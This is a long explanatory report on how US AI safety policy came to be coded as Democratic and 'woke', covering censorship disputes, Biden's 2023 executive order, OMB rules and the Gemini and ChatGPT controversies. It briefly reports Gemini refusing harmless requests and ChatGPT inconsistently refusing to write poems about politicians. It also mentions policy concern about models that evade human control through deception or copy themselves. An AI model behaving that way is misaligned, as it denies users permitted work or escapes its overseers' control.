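# How AI safety came to be treated as a Democratic and "woke" cause in the United States

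## Three meanings of "AI safety" and the social media censorship disputes before 2023

AI safety is the study and practice of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. It became a prominent subject of US federal policy in 2023, after ChatGPT had made capable language models familiar to the public. At first it was not associated with either party, but many Republican officials soon came to describe AI safety policy as part of a Democratic programme of equity rules and speech control. In 2025 President Trump's administration dropped the word "safety" from the name of the federal AI testing body, and Trump signed an order against "woke AI", critics' term for systems they believe favour left-wing positions on race, sex and identity over accuracy. Supporters of safety policy answered that their main worries were weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, which have little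 to do with identity or speech.

Both sides had some evidence for their view, because people used the word "safety" for quite different kinds of work. Much of the Republican suspicion is also older than AI policy. It grew out of a fight over who decided what Americans could post on Facebook and Twitter in 2020 and 2021, and the later argument about AI is hard to follow without knowing about that fight.

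### Weapons, hiring and false claims

Catastrophic risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass harm, for example by helping someone build a weapon. Pre-deployment testing checks a model for dangerous abilities before its public release. For example, biologists might ask a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, what a would-be bioweapon maker would ask: how to obtain a pathogen, how to grow it and what to do when a step fails. They then compare the answers with what a novice could find through a search engine. If the model gives much more help than a search engine, the company can train it to refuse, put filters around it or hold back its release. The model's answers on political questions such as abortion are irrelevant to this testing.

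Algorithmic discrimination occurs when an automated system unjustifiably treats people worse because of their race, sex or another protected trait. The typical remedy is an audit. Suppose an employer uses software to sort job applications, and it passes 50 of every 100 men to the interview stage but only 35 of every 100 women. The auditor divides the women's rate by the men's and gets 0.7. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below four-fifths as a sign of adverse impact, so the employer would have to either change the software or show that it measures something the job requires. The issue is political because Americans disagree about whether an unequal result is itself evidence of unfair treatment.

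Misinformation calls for a different kind of remedy. A company that wants to keep false election claims off its platform, or out of its chatbot's answers, must first decide which claims are false. This is easy for a post telling people to vote by text message, but hard for one saying that postal voting invites fraud, which mixes fact, prediction and opinion. Because the remedy acts on speech itself, a government that imposes it, or pressures a company to do so, directly raises First Amendment problems that testing an AI model for weapons knowledge ordinarily does not.

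These meanings overlap more inside an AI company than their definitions suggest. Developers use much the same training to make a model refuse to give a nerve agent recipe as to make it refuse to tell an insulting joke about women, and the same team may well do both. A critic who saw a chatbot decline the joke and concluded that "safety" meant enforced politeness was generalising from a real observation, but it doesn't follow that the people testing models for weapons risks were also enforcing politeness.

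The word "safety" also had a history at social media companies, which had long used "trust and safety" as the name for departments handling spam, fraud, child abuse images, harassment and, later, misinformation. These departments moderated content by removing, labelling or demoting users' posts. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court's ruling on federal contacts with the platforms, Justice Amy Coney Barrett (2024) described how the practice grew. Facebook began to fact-check and demote misleading election claims in 2016 and to remove false health claims in 2018. YouTube announced in 2019 that it would cut off advertising income for channels promoting anti-vaccine messages. The pandemic and the 2020 election then brought far more posts under such rules. So when the federal government opened an AI Safety Institute in 2023, a conservative who had lost an account under a platform's safety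 policy already associated safety officials with content moderation.

### How an issue acquires a party

Partisan coding occurs when people come to see an issue as belonging to one party and so judge it by who supports it. New and technical issues are especially prone to this. Few voters in 2023 had a considered view on pre-deployment testing, for example, and people without a view can adopt one from party cues, which are signals from a party's leaders.

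Partisan coding of an issue can show up in what party leaders say, how legislators vote, and whether the two parties' voters answer pollsters differently. These don't always match. Leaders may attack a policy for years while their own voters still like it, and legislators may vote against a bill because of who wrote it. If the parties' leaders disagree but their voters agree, the coding is shallow, and the leaders could undo it fairly quickly by changing their minds.

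The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began with bipartisan support but became a partisan target before AI did. Both chambers of Congress passed the bill creating it unanimously, and Trump signed it in November 2018. Some years later, Republican investigators under Senator Ted Cruz used the subtitle of the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Mechanics of Government Censorship* to accuse the Biden administration of having turned the agency into "the Thought Police".

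### Switchboarding and the Election Integrity Partnership

Congress created CISA to protect federal networks and critical infrastructure from physical and digital attack. Election systems had been classed as critical infrastructure since just after the 2016 election, and CISA's staff understood their job to include dealing with false claims about voting. In 2020 they ran a process they called switchboarding, in which state and local election officials sent CISA false posts they had seen and CISA forwarded them to the platforms. In one exchange that Cruz's committee reproduced, a Maryland official emailed a few tweets about mail-in ballots to Brian Scully, who led the work. Scully passed them to Twitter, which promised to escalate them and later reported that it had acted on them for violating its policies.

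Most election offices had nobody to monitor social media. A couple of Stanford students interning at CISA noticed this, and their conversations with Scully and with the Stanford Internet Observatory led to the Election Integrity Partnership. Stanford and the University of Washington set it up in the summer of 2020, and the analytics firm Graphika and the Atlantic Council, a think tank, worked with them. In the two months before the election, the partnership sent platforms more than 600 "tickets" about posts it considered misleading. It also publicly graded the platforms' election rules, and several companies changed their rules after seeing their grades.

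The Senate Commerce Committee argued that CISA had no statutory authority for any of this, ignored the difference between foreign and American speakers, and had private partners do work that the Constitution forbade it to do itself. The committee's best evidence on the point about American speakers came from Alex Stamos, the director of the Stanford observatory, who said in November 2020 that almost all of the election misinformation was domestic. Alongside misinformation and disinformation, CISA also had a category called malinformation, meaning factual information used out of context to mislead or harm, which gave the agency a reason to look at true statements.

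The defence is that the platforms made the decisions. Barrett noted that CISA typically told companies it would neither favour nor penalise them for how they handled a report. Scully testified that the platforms applied their own policies, but acknowledged that they would not have moderated the posts if nobody had flagged them. By the partnership's own count, platforms acted on only about a third of the links it reported. This looks more like passing on tips than giving orders, though many people would still object to a federal agency taking part.

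The dates also fit badly with the committee's subtitle. By the committee's own account, the switchboarding during the 2020 election and the founding of the partnership both happened while Trump was president. Under Biden, CISA renamed a team whose work the committee described as no longer confined to foreign actors, and the National Science Foundation gave the two universities a $3 million grant. CISA stopped forwarding reports in mid-2022.

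### White House pressure and *Murthy v. Missouri*

The stronger evidence of jawboning concerns the White House and Covid. Jawboning is informal government pressure on private companies to restrict speech that the government could not lawfully ban. From early 2021, the White House's director of digital strategy and members of its Covid team questioned Facebook in detail about vaccine posts and pushed it, sometimes roughly, to suppress some of them. When Facebook left one post up, the director complained that the "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection". Another official wrote that the White House was considering its options. White House spokespeople also publicly raised the possibility of changes to antitrust law and to Section 230, the statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. A company lawyer could easily have read these remarks together as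 a threat.

Missouri, Louisiana and five individual users sued in 2022. On 4 July 2023 a federal judge in Louisiana ordered many agencies and officials to stop urging platforms to remove protected speech. The appeals court narrowed the order but agreed that the White House, the Surgeon General's office and the FBI had probably coerced the platforms. It found that CISA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had significantly encouraged removals without coercing anyone.

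The Supreme Court reversed in June 2024, by six votes to three, because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the rule that a person may sue only over an injury that the defendant caused and that the court can repair. Because the plaintiffs wanted an order about future conduct, Barrett required them to show a substantial risk that, in the near future, at least one platform would restrict at least one plaintiff's speech in response to at least one of the government defendants. To use past events as evidence of that risk, a plaintiff had to show that a particular official had pressed one platform about one topic, and that the platform had then acted against that plaintiff on that topic. Amy Howe, in *Justices side with Biden over government's influence on social media content moderation*, wrote that the Court found no "concrete link" between the restrictions and the officials' conduct.

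Timing was the main weakness in the plaintiffs' case. Facebook had announced wider Covid rules in early February 2021, before White House officials began communicating with it. Jill Hines, a health activist, had the strongest case of any plaintiff, but Facebook had started to restrict her before nearly all of its contacts with the White House and the CDC, and those contacts had largely subsided by the time she sued. Platforms also sometimes told officials that a post they had flagged broke no rule. Barrett added that many of the trial court's findings appeared to be clearly wrong. For example, the trial judge had cited a "streamlined process for censorship requests" at Twitter, but the evidence concerned a portal that Twitter mentioned when an official asked it to remove an account impersonating Biden's granddaughter.

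The Court did not rule that the officials behaved lawfully. Barrett accepted that the government had played a role in at least some moderation decisions, and she said the Court took no view on whether the appeals court had used the right test for when official pressure turns a private decision into a government one. Justice Samuel Alito's dissent in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), joined by Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, opened with the trial judge's description of a "far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign" by high-ranking officials. The majority declined to decide whether that censorship happened, so the case is not proof either way.

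Two months after the ruling, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's parent company Meta, wrote to Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee. He said that senior Biden officials had "repeatedly pressured" his staff for months over Covid posts, including humour and satire, and that the pressure was wrong. The White House responded that it had encouraged responsible action during a deadly pandemic and that companies should make independent choices about what they present. The Associated Press' *Zuckerberg says the White House pressured Facebook to ‘censor’ some COVID-19 content* reports both the letter and the response. Tom Emmer, the third-ranking House Republican, wrote that the letter "leaves no room for doubt", according to The Hill's *House Republicans take victory lap over Mark Zuckerberg letter* (2024).

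Zuckerberg also wrote that the decision to remove content was Meta's, in a passage quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Zuckerberg Says White House 'Pressured' Meta to Pull Covid Posts* (2024). He had by then spent some time trying to repair his company's standing with conservatives, and he was writing to an ally of Trump ten weeks before an election. But he ran the company he said officials had pressured, and the emails in the court record fit his account. The evidence that officials applied pressure is good, but it is much less clear how many posts came down because of it.

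The lawsuit ended in March 2026 in a settlement between the plaintiffs and a Trump administration that already agreed with them. Two of the original plaintiffs had left the case to take jobs in federal health agencies. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree* bars the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA for ten years from threatening five named platforms with punishment to make them suppress protected speech, but it covers only the plaintiffs' own posts. Officials may still give platforms information and call a post wrong. Judge Terry Doughty approved the deal, according to Particle News' *Judge approves 10 year decree curbing federal pressure on social media*.

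Eric Schmitt, who had brought the case as Missouri's attorney general and was now a senator, said in his office's *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026) that the settlement "concludes" that the government censored Americans. The decree opens with Trump's own assertion that the government did so, but the parties agreed that, apart from what its text explicitly states, nobody should read it as an admission about the truth of any allegation.

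### The science foundation grants bring in AI

Until then, the dispute had been about moderation by people. AI entered it in February 2024, when Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee and its subcommittee on the "weaponization" of government published a report on grants from the National Science Foundation. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the foundation had awarded nearly $40 million, including $13 million to three universities and a software company for AI tools against misinformation. One of these tools, the University of Michigan's WiseDex, received $750,000. Human moderators are slow and expensive, and the investigators feared that a program that sorts posts automatically could let whichever government or company controlled it restrict far more speech, far faster.

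Three Democrats on the House Science Committee replied the next day in *Ranking Members Lofgren, Foushee, and Stevens React to Republican Judiciary Committee Targeting* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2024). They called the report part of a long campaign to intimidate scientists and compared it with earlier Republican attacks on climate researchers. They said the people under attack, some of them undergraduates, had received death threats. They also said Russia, China, Iran and North Korea were using disinformation against Americans while Congress targeted the people who studied it.

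The two sides mostly argued about different things. The Democrats defended the researchers' motives and the seriousness of the problem, and they were right to object to the threats to students, but they said little about what happens when someone deploys such a tool. The Republicans treated paying for a tool as if it were ordering its use, though a research grant does not oblige any platform to delete anything.

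Representative Harriet Hageman's *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI* (2026) later extended the argument to AI. Hageman, a Wyoming Republican who sat on the weaponization subcommittee, began with Covid and the grants. Then, drawing on a second House report of December 2024, she treated federal rules for AI models as another form of censorship. Her evidence included official pressure on companies to "advance equity" and the fact that companies had let the government inspect new models before release. Such pre-deployment testing is the main tool against catastrophic risk, but she did not mention weapons when she listed it.

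Cruz's committee drew a similar conclusion from CISA's history. Its members recommended that, before considering any new federal AI regulation, Congress pass guardrails to stop the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the former AI Safety Institute, from curtailing speech "in the name of addressing so-called harms". The reasoning has some force, because CISA began with a narrow security task and unanimous support, and its staff then stretched that task. A testing body with early access to every important model could do the same. That risk supports writing limits into the body's charter, as the committee asked, but it is no reason to think that testing for weapons knowledge is a way of controlling speech.

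### Where the parties stood on AI before the quarrel

In December 2020, a month after losing the election, Trump signed Executive Order 13960, on trustworthy AI in the federal government. The order set nine principles for agencies to follow when they built, bought or used AI (Federal Register, 2020). Their systems had to be "safe, secure, and resilient", accurate, understandable and open to regular testing, and agencies had to be able to switch off any system that did not work as intended. Trump also told agencies to protect privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Each agency had to list its uses of AI every year and fix or retire those that did not meet the principles.

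Much of this vocabulary would later sound Democratic, but nobody treated it that way then. Congress afterwards directed the White House budget office to consider Trump's principles when writing its own AI guidance, according to statutory notes reprinted on CustomsMobile. The order's significance is limited, though, because it left out defence systems, the intelligence agencies and AI research, and put no duties on private developers. "Safe" meant that an agency's own software should work and withstand attack. Trump was not taking a position on bioweapons or loss of control, which hardly anyone in Washington was discussing in 2020.

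In 2023 senators from both parties worked together on AI. In May a Senate judiciary subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, heard Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, propose a new federal agency to license the most capable models. Hawley asked whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb. In July the same subcommittee heard Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warn that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. That month Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, introduced a bill to have the health department assess that danger. In the autumn Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, ran a series of closed forums on AI with another Democrat and two Republicans.

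Blumenthal and Hawley went furthest. Their September 2023 framework called for an independent oversight body that would license advanced general-purpose models, with pre-deployment testing and incident reports as conditions of the licence. They also wanted companies to be liable when their systems violated civil rights. Hawley, one of the Senate's most conservative members, had thus backed a plan that covered both catastrophic risk and discrimination, a month before President Biden issued an executive order covering both.

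Judging by what leaders said, AI safety was not a partisan issue in 2023. Votes provide less evidence of bipartisan support than the list of joint proposals suggests. Neither the Blumenthal–Hawley framework nor the Markey–Budd bill reached a vote of the full Senate that year, so no senator had to choose between a safety rule and their party's wishes.

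## Biden's executive order of October 2023 and its equity provisions

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, while the Senate's proposals were still waiting for a vote. The official text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is 36 pages long and covers subjects including bioweapons, tenant screening, skilled immigration, hospital errors and crime forecasting. The order gave federal agencies eight principles to follow. The first was that AI must be safe and secure, and the fourth was that AI policy must be consistent with advancing equity and civil rights. Much of the later dispute over the order was about how these two principles were related, which varies from section to section.

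### The reporting duty on developers

The order's main demand on AI companies, in section 4.2, concerns "dual-use foundation models". The order defines these as large general-purpose models that are very good, or could easily be modified to be very good, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. It gives three examples: a model that makes it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, one that enables powerful cyberattacks, and one that evades human control through deception. All three are catastrophic risks, and the definition doesn't mention bias.

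Nobody can tell exactly what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so the order used computing power as a stand-in for capability until the Commerce Department settled on a better measure. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic). Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about a fifth of that, so the requirement would mostly apply to the next generation of models. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, presumably because a much smaller biological model might help someone design a pathogen. Owners also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations per second, the rate at which a cluster would reach the general threshold in about eleven and a half days.

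Companies above the threshold had to tell the government how they planned to train their models, how they guarded against theft, who held the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how the models performed in red-team tests, where testers try to make a model misbehave. They did not need permission to train or release anything, so the requirement was much weaker than the licensing that Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed the month before.

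Biden relied on the legal authority of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. Adam Thierer, a fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called this kind of policymaking "executive fiat" when he testified to a House subcommittee (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "White House Overreach on AI"*, 2024). He argued that Congress had meant the Act to encourage production and that Biden was using it to curtail some kinds of innovation. He cited a letter to the Commerce Department in which twenty state attorneys general made the same complaint and also asked for protection against government censorship. But the Act also lets the government demand information from companies, and Commerce had long used it to survey defence suppliers. A reporting requirement fits that power reasonably well, though a licensing scheme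 would not have. No court ever ruled on whether the Act permitted Biden's use of it.

Section 3 of the order defines red-teaming as a search for flaws such as "harmful or discriminatory outputs", and companies had to report the results of red-team tests based on guidance that NIST had yet to write. Until NIST wrote it, the reports had to cover biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication and the use of software to influence real or virtual events. Discrimination isn't on that interim list, which is probably the best guide to what the drafters considered urgent. But a suspicious reader could fairly see an opening for NIST to add tests for discriminatory answers to its guidance, which would have required companies to report those results too, under a national defence statute.

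### The equity principle and section 7

Section 2(d) required AI policies to be "consistent with my Administration's dedication to advancing equity and civil rights". Biden said he would not tolerate the use of AI to disadvantage people who already lacked equal opportunity, and he named hiring, housing and health care as fields where AI had deepened discrimination. Equity was one of eight principles that agencies had to follow, "as appropriate", in everything they did under the order, including the work on weapons and cyberattacks.

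Section 7 turned the principle into assignments:

- The Attorney General had 90 days to convene the heads of the federal civil rights offices, and a year to report on AI in sentencing, bail, parole and policing.
- The health and agriculture departments had to advise states and localities on automated decisions about benefits, including how applicants could appeal to a human being.
- The Labor Department had to publish guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in AI-assisted hiring.
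- The housing department had to do the same for tenant-screening software.

Many of the equity provisions concerned laws already in force. Landlords were already barred from discriminating, whether or not they used software to do it, and Biden was asking agencies to explain how existing statutes applied to the new tools. Other provisions went further. The plan for public benefits was to include analysis of whether algorithms achieved "equitable and just outcomes", which is a broader test than whether anyone broke the law, and one that many conservatives reject. Biden also told officials to consult the director of the White House Gender Policy Council on recruiting AI staff, which had no obvious connection to dangerous models.

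Little of the order concerns speech. Biden listed disinformation among the harms of irresponsible AI use, but the section on AI-generated content is mostly about labelling it, detecting it and authenticating the government's own material. He came closest to content moderation in the rules for agencies' own use of AI, where he asked for recommendations on safeguards against "discriminatory, misleading, inflammatory, unsafe, or deceptive outputs" from generative AI. Such safeguards are sensible enough for a government chatbot that answers tax questions, but seeing "misleading" and "inflammatory" listed with "unsafe" was worrying to someone who remembered CISA's category of malinformation.

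### Which provisions bound private companies

Very little of the order bound anyone outside the government. AGORA, a database of AI policies, classifies the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* as applying primarily to government rather than the private sector. The reporting duty was the main exception. Biden also told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for cyberattacks, but the rules would bind no one until Commerce finalized them. Laboratories that took federal money for life-sciences research would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened orders for dangerous sequences.

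The equity provisions in Section 7 worked through agencies and imposed no comparable duty on private companies. They called for guidance and enforcement of existing law, and only "encouraged" some financial regulators to consider using powers they already had. The compulsory parts of the order were therefore almost entirely about weapons, cyberattacks and powerful models.

Thierer warned that voluntary guidelines would be used to build a "back-door regulatory regime", according to R Street Institute's *Biden touts safety in AI order that gives feds more control*. Section 4.3 of the order gives him some support. It directed the Department of Homeland Security to incorporate NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023, into safety guidelines for owners of critical infrastructure. Agencies were then to take steps towards making appropriate parts of those guidelines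 mandatory. NIST's framework lists managing harmful bias among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. Voluntary guidance could thus have become a legal duty for a power company, for example, though agencies would still have needed authority from Congress to impose it.

### One list for bioweapons and bias

The White House had been grouping these risks together since before the order. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made a set of voluntary commitments, reported in EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). Eight more companies joined in September. The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has three headings: safety, security and trust. Under "safety", the companies promised red-team tests that would pay significant attention to five things:

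- biological, chemical and radiological risks
- cyber capabilities
- the effects of connecting models to tools and physical systems
- a model's capacity to copy itself
- "societal risks, such as bias and discrimination"

The fifth item could easily have gone under "trust", where the White House put most of its other language about bias. The companies also promised to share information on "trust and safety risks" and to empower their trust and safety teams, a phrase already familiar from content moderation. The commitments were not legally binding, and those about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. But the leading developers had now signed a list that included both a model's help with nerve agents and its treatment of women as safety problems.

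The AI Safety Institute also had a broad remit. Vice President Kamala Harris announced it two days after Biden signed the order, and the Commerce Department set it up inside NIST. Its first job was to develop tests and guidelines for dangerous capabilities, but the White House also wanted it to produce technical guidance for regulators on watermarking, content authentication and algorithmic discrimination. In February 2024 Commerce added a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and civil society groups to help. The institute had no power to regulate, and developers gave it access to their models by agreement.

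NIST's generative AI guidance shows most clearly how catastrophic harm, discrimination and misinformation were grouped together. Biden had asked for a companion to the Risk Management Framework within 270 days, and NIST published it on the deadline, 26 July 2024. The guidance lists twelve risks in alphabetical order, without ranking them. Information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons comes first, harmful bias is in the middle, and "information integrity", which covers misinformation and disinformation, comes a little later. The list is a convenient checklist for engineers, and following it was voluntary. Politically, though, a senator who cared about the first item and disliked the others had no separate document to support.

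### Rights and safety side by side in M-24-10

The Office of Management and Budget separated safety from rights more clearly. In March 2024 its director, Shalanda Young (2024), set rules for agencies' own AI systems in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a memo usually known as M-24-10. The rules depended on whether a system was "safety-impacting" or "rights-impacting". As Friedler and Selbst (2025) summarise the definitions in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, safety-impacting systems significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets, and rights-impacting systems significantly affect civil rights, privacy, equal opportunity or access to services. Some uses fell into these categories automatically, including election infrastructure, self-driving vehicles and biometric identification,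 according to IAPP's *U.S. OMB lays the groundwork for federal AI usage with memo*.

For both kinds, an agency had to write an impact assessment, test the system in realistic conditions, have it reviewed by someone who had not helped develop it, and keep monitoring it. Unless it obtained an extension or a waiver, the agency had to switch off any system that did not comply by 1 December 2024. Rights-impacting systems also had to pass an equity check. If the Department of Veterans Affairs used a program to predict which patients needed extra care, it would have to find out whether the program was less accurate for some demographic groups, and reduce disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias or that would "decrease equity". It would also have to consult the people affected, tell patients about decisions that went against them and, where practicable, let them appeal to a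 person or opt out.

Under the memo, a program that only ran a water-treatment plant would not need the equity check. Every impact assessment still had to pay special attention to "underserved communities", but the memo separated safety from equity more clearly than the voluntary commitments or the NIST guidance did. "Safety" in the memo also had little to do with frontier models. Its meaning was closer to a bridge inspector's, and close to what Trump had meant by "safe" in his 2020 order. Young noted that the memo governed only agencies' use of AI and created no obligations for the public.

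The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) received more than 200 written comments on the draft and answered them in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). Some commenters wanted tiers of high, limited and low risk, as in the European Union's AI Act. OMB preferred its two categories, which it thought were more streamlined. Another commenter doubted that OMB could order agencies to stop using a system, and OMB replied that Congress had given it that authority in laws of 2020 and 2022.

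### Why the White House combined them

The AI in Government Act of 2020, which Trump signed, required the Office of Management and Budget to write guidance that would, among other things, mitigate bias in federal AI. No guidance had appeared by 2022, so a second law that year repeated the requirement. Biden could therefore present the order's rules for agencies as overdue work that Congress had ordered, and much of section 7 as the enforcement of civil rights statutes that nobody proposed to repeal.

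The equity provisions also partly reflect who had been working on AI policy. Sorelle Friedler helped write the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a White House paper published in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out, and contributed to M-24-10. Friedler and Selbst trace both documents to 2014, when a coalition of civil rights groups published principles for "big data" and President Obama's advisers warned that data analysis could erode protections in housing, credit and employment. Journalists and academics then documented cases of bias. In 2016, for example, the news organisation ProPublica investigated racial bias in the errors of a program used before criminal trials. Biden's science office had instructions to develop technology policy with equity in mind, and the Blueprint was one result.

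When the public suddenly began to worry about advanced AI, the White House already had a civil rights programme with a draft text, experienced staff and organised supporters. Policy on catastrophic risk had much less preparation and support. Biden's order directed the budget office to make many of the Blueprint's practices binding on agencies, and the office's memo, M-24-10, repeated some of the Blueprint's sentences almost word for word. In the order's opening section, Biden also argued more generally that the country could enjoy AI's benefits only by reducing its risks, from discrimination to threats to national security.

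These are good reasons for having both policies, but they don't explain why both had to be in one order. Biden left AI in national security systems to a separate memorandum, so he could presumably have done the same for frontier models. A narrower order would have lost the civil rights coalition's support for the safety provisions, and in October 2023, when senators from both parties were proposing AI licences, combining the two policies may not have seemed politically risky.

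### Thierer's criticism and the record of Congress

Thierer thought the order had done a great deal of harm, though he blamed its mixture of subjects less than Biden's decision to act without working with Congress first. When Republicans promised in their July 2024 platform to repeal the order, he said it had "quickly politicized this issue and derailed the bipartisan momentum for legislative action", in a statement reproduced in R Street Institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order*.

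The claim about momentum is weak. None of the Senate's main proposals had come to a vote before the order, and in his first reaction, in R Street Institute's *Safety First*, Thierer himself wrote that "the lack of congressional action" would make it easier for agencies to regulate. Bipartisan cooperation also continued after the order. Two weeks later, John Thune, then the second-ranking Senate Republican, introduced a bill on high-risk AI systems with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Schumer's forums ran until December, and the four senators behind them published a joint roadmap the following May.

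In February 2024 the leaders of both parties in the House created an AI task force led by two Californians, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu. Thierer welcomed it as a sensible step and said it was more important because it was bipartisan. He doubted that this Congress would pass anything, citing the election-year calendar and the danger of putting every AI issue into one huge bill. Brookings' *How Congress can secure Biden's AI legacy* (2024) also described national rules as stalled for lack of congressional support. Congress rarely passes broad technology laws, and it probably would not have passed one in 2024 whatever Biden had done.

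His other claim, that the order politicised the issue, is more plausible. After October 2023 a Republican who supported reporting by frontier developers was supporting a Biden policy, and the party's platform soon made opposition official. It is less clear that leaving out equity would have helped with critics like Thierer. Thierer attacked the reporting duty in his testimony before he turned to algorithmic discrimination, and elsewhere in the same submission he complained that AI policy was too preoccupied with "hypothetical, worst-case scenarios" out of science fiction. He also accused the order of treating AI services as "guilty until proven innocent", which does not fit the rule well, since companies could release whatever they liked as long as they filed a report.

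His claim about the order's durability was better supported. He pointed out in a footnote that a different president could change an executive order "with the stroke of a pen", and Trump revoked Biden's on his first day back in office.

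## 2024: Republicans describe AI safety rules as censorship

For more than a year, Trump had been promising to cancel Biden's executive order on AI. On 2 December 2023, about a month after Biden signed it, Trump told a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, that he would cancel the order and, from his first day in office, ban the use of AI to "censor the speech of American citizens", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*.

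Trump's promises to cancel the order and to ban AI censorship were separate, though he made them in one sentence. The order required companies to report on the training and testing of their largest models, and revoking it would end that requirement. But it didn't tell anyone to remove posts, so revoking it wouldn't change the platforms' automatic filters. A ban would need a new rule, and Trump didn't say whether it would cover the filters that companies run for their own reasons, which catch spam and child abuse images as well as opinions. Still, by combining the two promises he gave his voters a simple description of the order as a speech measure, and few of them can have heard any other.

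Trump's evidence was thin. He told the crowd that Biden's homeland security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, had "even admitted" that week to weaponizing AI against Americans for their political speech, according to The Post Millennial's *Trump vows to protect free speech by revoking Biden's executive order*. The Washington Examiner gave a much milder account, in which Mayorkas spoke well of AI and thought that work on its risks, including misinformation, was on the "right path". The only federally funded programme the Examiner mentioned was iVerify, a United Nations tool that helps developing countries identify false claims.

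### Gemini's images and ChatGPT's poems

In early February 2024, Google let users of its Gemini chatbot generate pictures of people. Within three weeks, users were sharing images of Black and Asian people in German Second World War uniforms and of American founding fathers who weren't white. Google switched the feature off, and the next day a senior vice president, Raghavan (2024), gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*.

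Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for a picture of football players or a person walking a dog may not want to see people of only one ethnicity. The tuning did not account for requests where a range is plainly wrong, such as those about a particular historical setting. Separately, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that the responses had shown bias and were "completely unacceptable", in a memo that NPR reviewed and Michigan Public (2024) reported.

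The critics were right that this was more than a random glitch, because Google had deliberately chosen how its product should depict people and then applied that choice badly. Raghavan also described the tuning for variety alongside the tuning that kept Gemini from producing violent or sexually explicit images, so Google treated the two as much the same job. People who already suspected that "safety" was a cover for identity politics could now point to pictures that needed no technical explanation.

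None of this involved weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Yet Pichai's remedies included better evaluations and red-teaming, which are the standard tools of safety testing. To find out whether its model misrepresents history, a company has to test it before release, much as it would to find out whether the model can help someone make a pathogen.

About two weeks before Google's pause, Congress heard a complaint about slanted chatbots at a hearing on AI and censorship held by Jordan's weaponization subcommittee. The witness, Greg Lukianoff, ran the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, and described himself as left-wing. In *Greg Lukianoff testimony before the House Judiciary Committee, February 6, 2024*, Lukianoff (2024) warned that a "regulatory panic" could leave a few people deciding what everyone else may say or even ask, in the name of "safety" or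 "alignment" (the field's word for making AI systems do what their designers intend).

He worried that companies had already built the biases of the expert class into their models, which they could do without government involvement. He also worried that heavy regulation would leave only a few large developers, whose models would then supply supposed facts that nobody could check against a competitor's. His answer to both was to have many developers, which he thought was the best protection even against "Skynet", the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films. Many people who work on catastrophic risk would disagree, since every additional developer of a dangerous model is another one that can make a mistake, but his position is serious and doesn't depend on any claim about wokeness.

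Lukianoff described a test that people could easily repeat. He said his staff had asked ChatGPT to write a poem about why Jim Jordan was the best politician in the country, and it refused. They then tried every member of the committee, he said, and it refused only for Republicans. A few minutes later, Stacey Plaskett, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, answered with a ChatGPT poem in praise of Jordan. The transcript of the House Judiciary Committee's *Hearing on the Weaponization of the Federal Government* (2024) lists twelve such poems that she put into the record. Eleven were about Republicans, including Dan Bishop, for whom Lukianoff had reported a refusal.

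A chatbot's answer to the same question can vary, and the two sides had also worded their requests a little differently. Plaskett's poems show that the refusals didn't follow a fixed rule, but not that ChatGPT treated the parties equally. To test that, someone would have to make the same request many times for each name and count the refusals.

The parties otherwise argued little about AI that day. Jordan spent his opening statement on White House pressure and the science foundation's grants. He quoted the University of Michigan team behind the WiseDex tool, who had offered to help platforms by "externalizing the difficult responsibility of censorship". Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, put Biden's executive order into the record. Several Democrats used their time to talk about Trump, presidential immunity and abortion. Lukianoff told them they would understand the problem immediately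 once a Republican administration tried the same thing.

### The party platform

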